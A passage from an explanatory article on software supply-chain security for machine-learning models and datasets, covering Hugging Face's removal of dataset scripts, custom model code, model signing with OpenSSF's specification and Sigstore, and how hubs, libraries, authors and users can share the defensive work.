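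The reasons Hugging Face's staff gave before the removal concern the company's own website, which shows a preview of each dataset. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the team turned off the preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". In *Convert dataset to Parquet*, the staff member albertvillanova gives "security reasons" for the same restriction. Neither post mentions the risk to users' machines, though that may have played a part.

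After the change, datasets that still had scripts stopped loading. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, had failed, and someone replied that nobody had had time to convert it yet. CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text for training programs to recognise names, also failed. *Cannot load Conll2003* recommends a converted copy from lhoestq, the developer who had removed scripts from the library. *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* suggests installing a version of the library from before 4.0.0, which gets the data back but also restores the load-time code.

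Hugging Face's staff did some of the conversions. *Convert to parquet (loading scripts are no longer supported)*, by davanstrien, describes the conversion of an image dataset whose script downloaded files from Zenodo, a research archive. The converted version stores the images in Parquet, a format for tables, and no longer depends on Zenodo. The script would have failed even in the old library because Zenodo had changed its interface.

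### Whether models could follow

A dataset script is only needed to produce the rows, so somebody can run it once, save the result and delete the script, but a model's code has to run on every new input. For models, the nearest equivalent to Parquet is a format such as ONNX, which stores the calculation as a graph of standard operations. This works well for many finished models, but it makes further training harder, and the program that reads the graph must already support every operation in it.

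Model weights have largely moved to formats that don't run code when loaded. In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) took over one such format, safetensors, from Hugging Face, whose developers hope to see a safe format used "everywhere by default". Most tokenisers can also be published as plain data. That leaves custom code for the architecture. Only a small share of repositories include it, but banning it would be far more disruptive than that share suggests, because many of the leading text-generation models need it.

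A smaller change would be for Transformers to use its own class whenever it has one, even with the trust flag on. Fine-tuned copies would then stop running old code inherited through `auto_map`. Models whose authors altered a supported design without renaming it would break or give wrong answers, so users would need a separate setting to choose the repository's class.

Removing scripts from the public library did not eliminate malicious datasets. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with one, and according to the later account that Schneier quotes, both weaknesses came from a data loader controlled by configuration. Models without Python files would carry the same risk if the library that read their settings were as permissive.

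### What a signature proves

Model signing lets a user check who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, made its signing format a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. It works in four steps:

1. The author's program hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
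2. It signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the signer is the expected one.
4. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

One signature can cover the weights, settings, tokeniser and Python files. Authors can use their own key or Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate linked to an existing login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a command-line tool for both jobs. For Heron, the commands would be:

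```bash
model_signing sign heron
model_signing verify heron --signature model.sig \
    --identity "<the author's identity>" \
    --identity_provider "<the login service>"
```

Signing would help against several of the attacks described earlier. Someone who found the author's hub token, registered an abandoned account name or altered a mirror could replace `modeling_heron.py` but could not sign the new file as the author. Users benefit only if they insist on a signature and learn the author's identity from somewhere other than the repository, where an attacker could replace it. A malicious distributor can still alter a model, remove the signature and hope that nobody asks for it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, therefore overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates this risk.

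The signature would be just as valid on the original Heron, with all six faults. It would not cover `heron-encoder` or the package that fault B installs, because neither was in the signed folder. CoSAI tells authors to test their models as well as sign them.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and settings outside the signed part. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack, but the paper says open hubs rarely do this.

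Many people also run a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits and often comes from someone other than the original author. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies in the GGUF format. None recorded enough about how the file was made for an outsider to recreate it exactly from that record. This is partly a fault of the format, because GGUF has no field for some of the information. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Without such a check, a signature on a quantised copy identifies its maker but does not show that the copy is faithful to the original.

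#### Who signs models

Only a few large publishers sign their models so far. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, but its *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental, and users have to run the check themselves. Neither document gives figures for how many users check the signatures.

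Google and its partners have tried making model signing automatic on Kaggle, Google's hub for data scientists. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. This is much easier for small authors, but an intruder who can upload through the author's account would presumably get a valid signature too. A separate signing key therefore gives better protection against fault A.

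CoSAI advises authors to sign as early as possible, hubs to check signatures after upload, and users to check them after download and again just before loading. The last check would also catch a file that somebody had edited in a shared folder.

### Dividing the work

Besides warnings, Siddiq and colleagues want hubs to provide default sandboxing, mandatory checks of where files came from and whether they have changed, stricter checks at upload, and a summary of the risks when a user loads a model. They also ask model authors to pin downloads and avoid pickle and `eval`.

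New architectures are the main difficulty, because a hub with strict rules could delay a model that thousands of people want on release day. Users in the same study expected maintainers to "just make it work". To avoid the trust flag, some copied repositories, edited the files or patched the library. Stricter rules could therefore push people towards unreviewed copies.

The cost of human review may be lower than it seems. The paper calls manual review impractical because authors add thousands of models a day, but few of those contain custom code. Even in its busiest month, Hugging Face gained only 4,898 repositories with such code. If a review took half an hour and each reviewer worked 160 hours a month, the hub would need:

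4,898 × 0.5 ÷ 160 ≈ 15 reviewers

Half an hour is a guess, and updates to existing models would add to the total. But a hub could skip any Python file whose hash matches one it has already approved, which should cover many fine-tuned copies. The approved code would have to be free of faults like D and F, because otherwise a copy with new settings could still be dangerous.

| Who | What they are best placed to do |
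|---|---|
| Author | Remove unnecessary code, revoke leaked tokens and choose commits to pin |
| Hub | Check every upload, block working credentials and show which files will run |
| Library developers | Check permission where the import happens and prefer built-in classes |
| User | Isolate the model and decide what data it can reach |

Hubs and library developers should act first, because a single change by them reaches every model, including those whose authors never read advice. Mandatory sandboxing is harder to justify for now, since a hub cannot enforce it on a user's computer and many models would need exceptions. Checking models at upload is more practical, but authors with few resources may not have time to fix the problems found, as happened with the GAIA dataset. Hugging Face could help as it did with datasets, by sending authors a finished change that adds a commit hash or replaces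 a pickle vocabulary with JSON.
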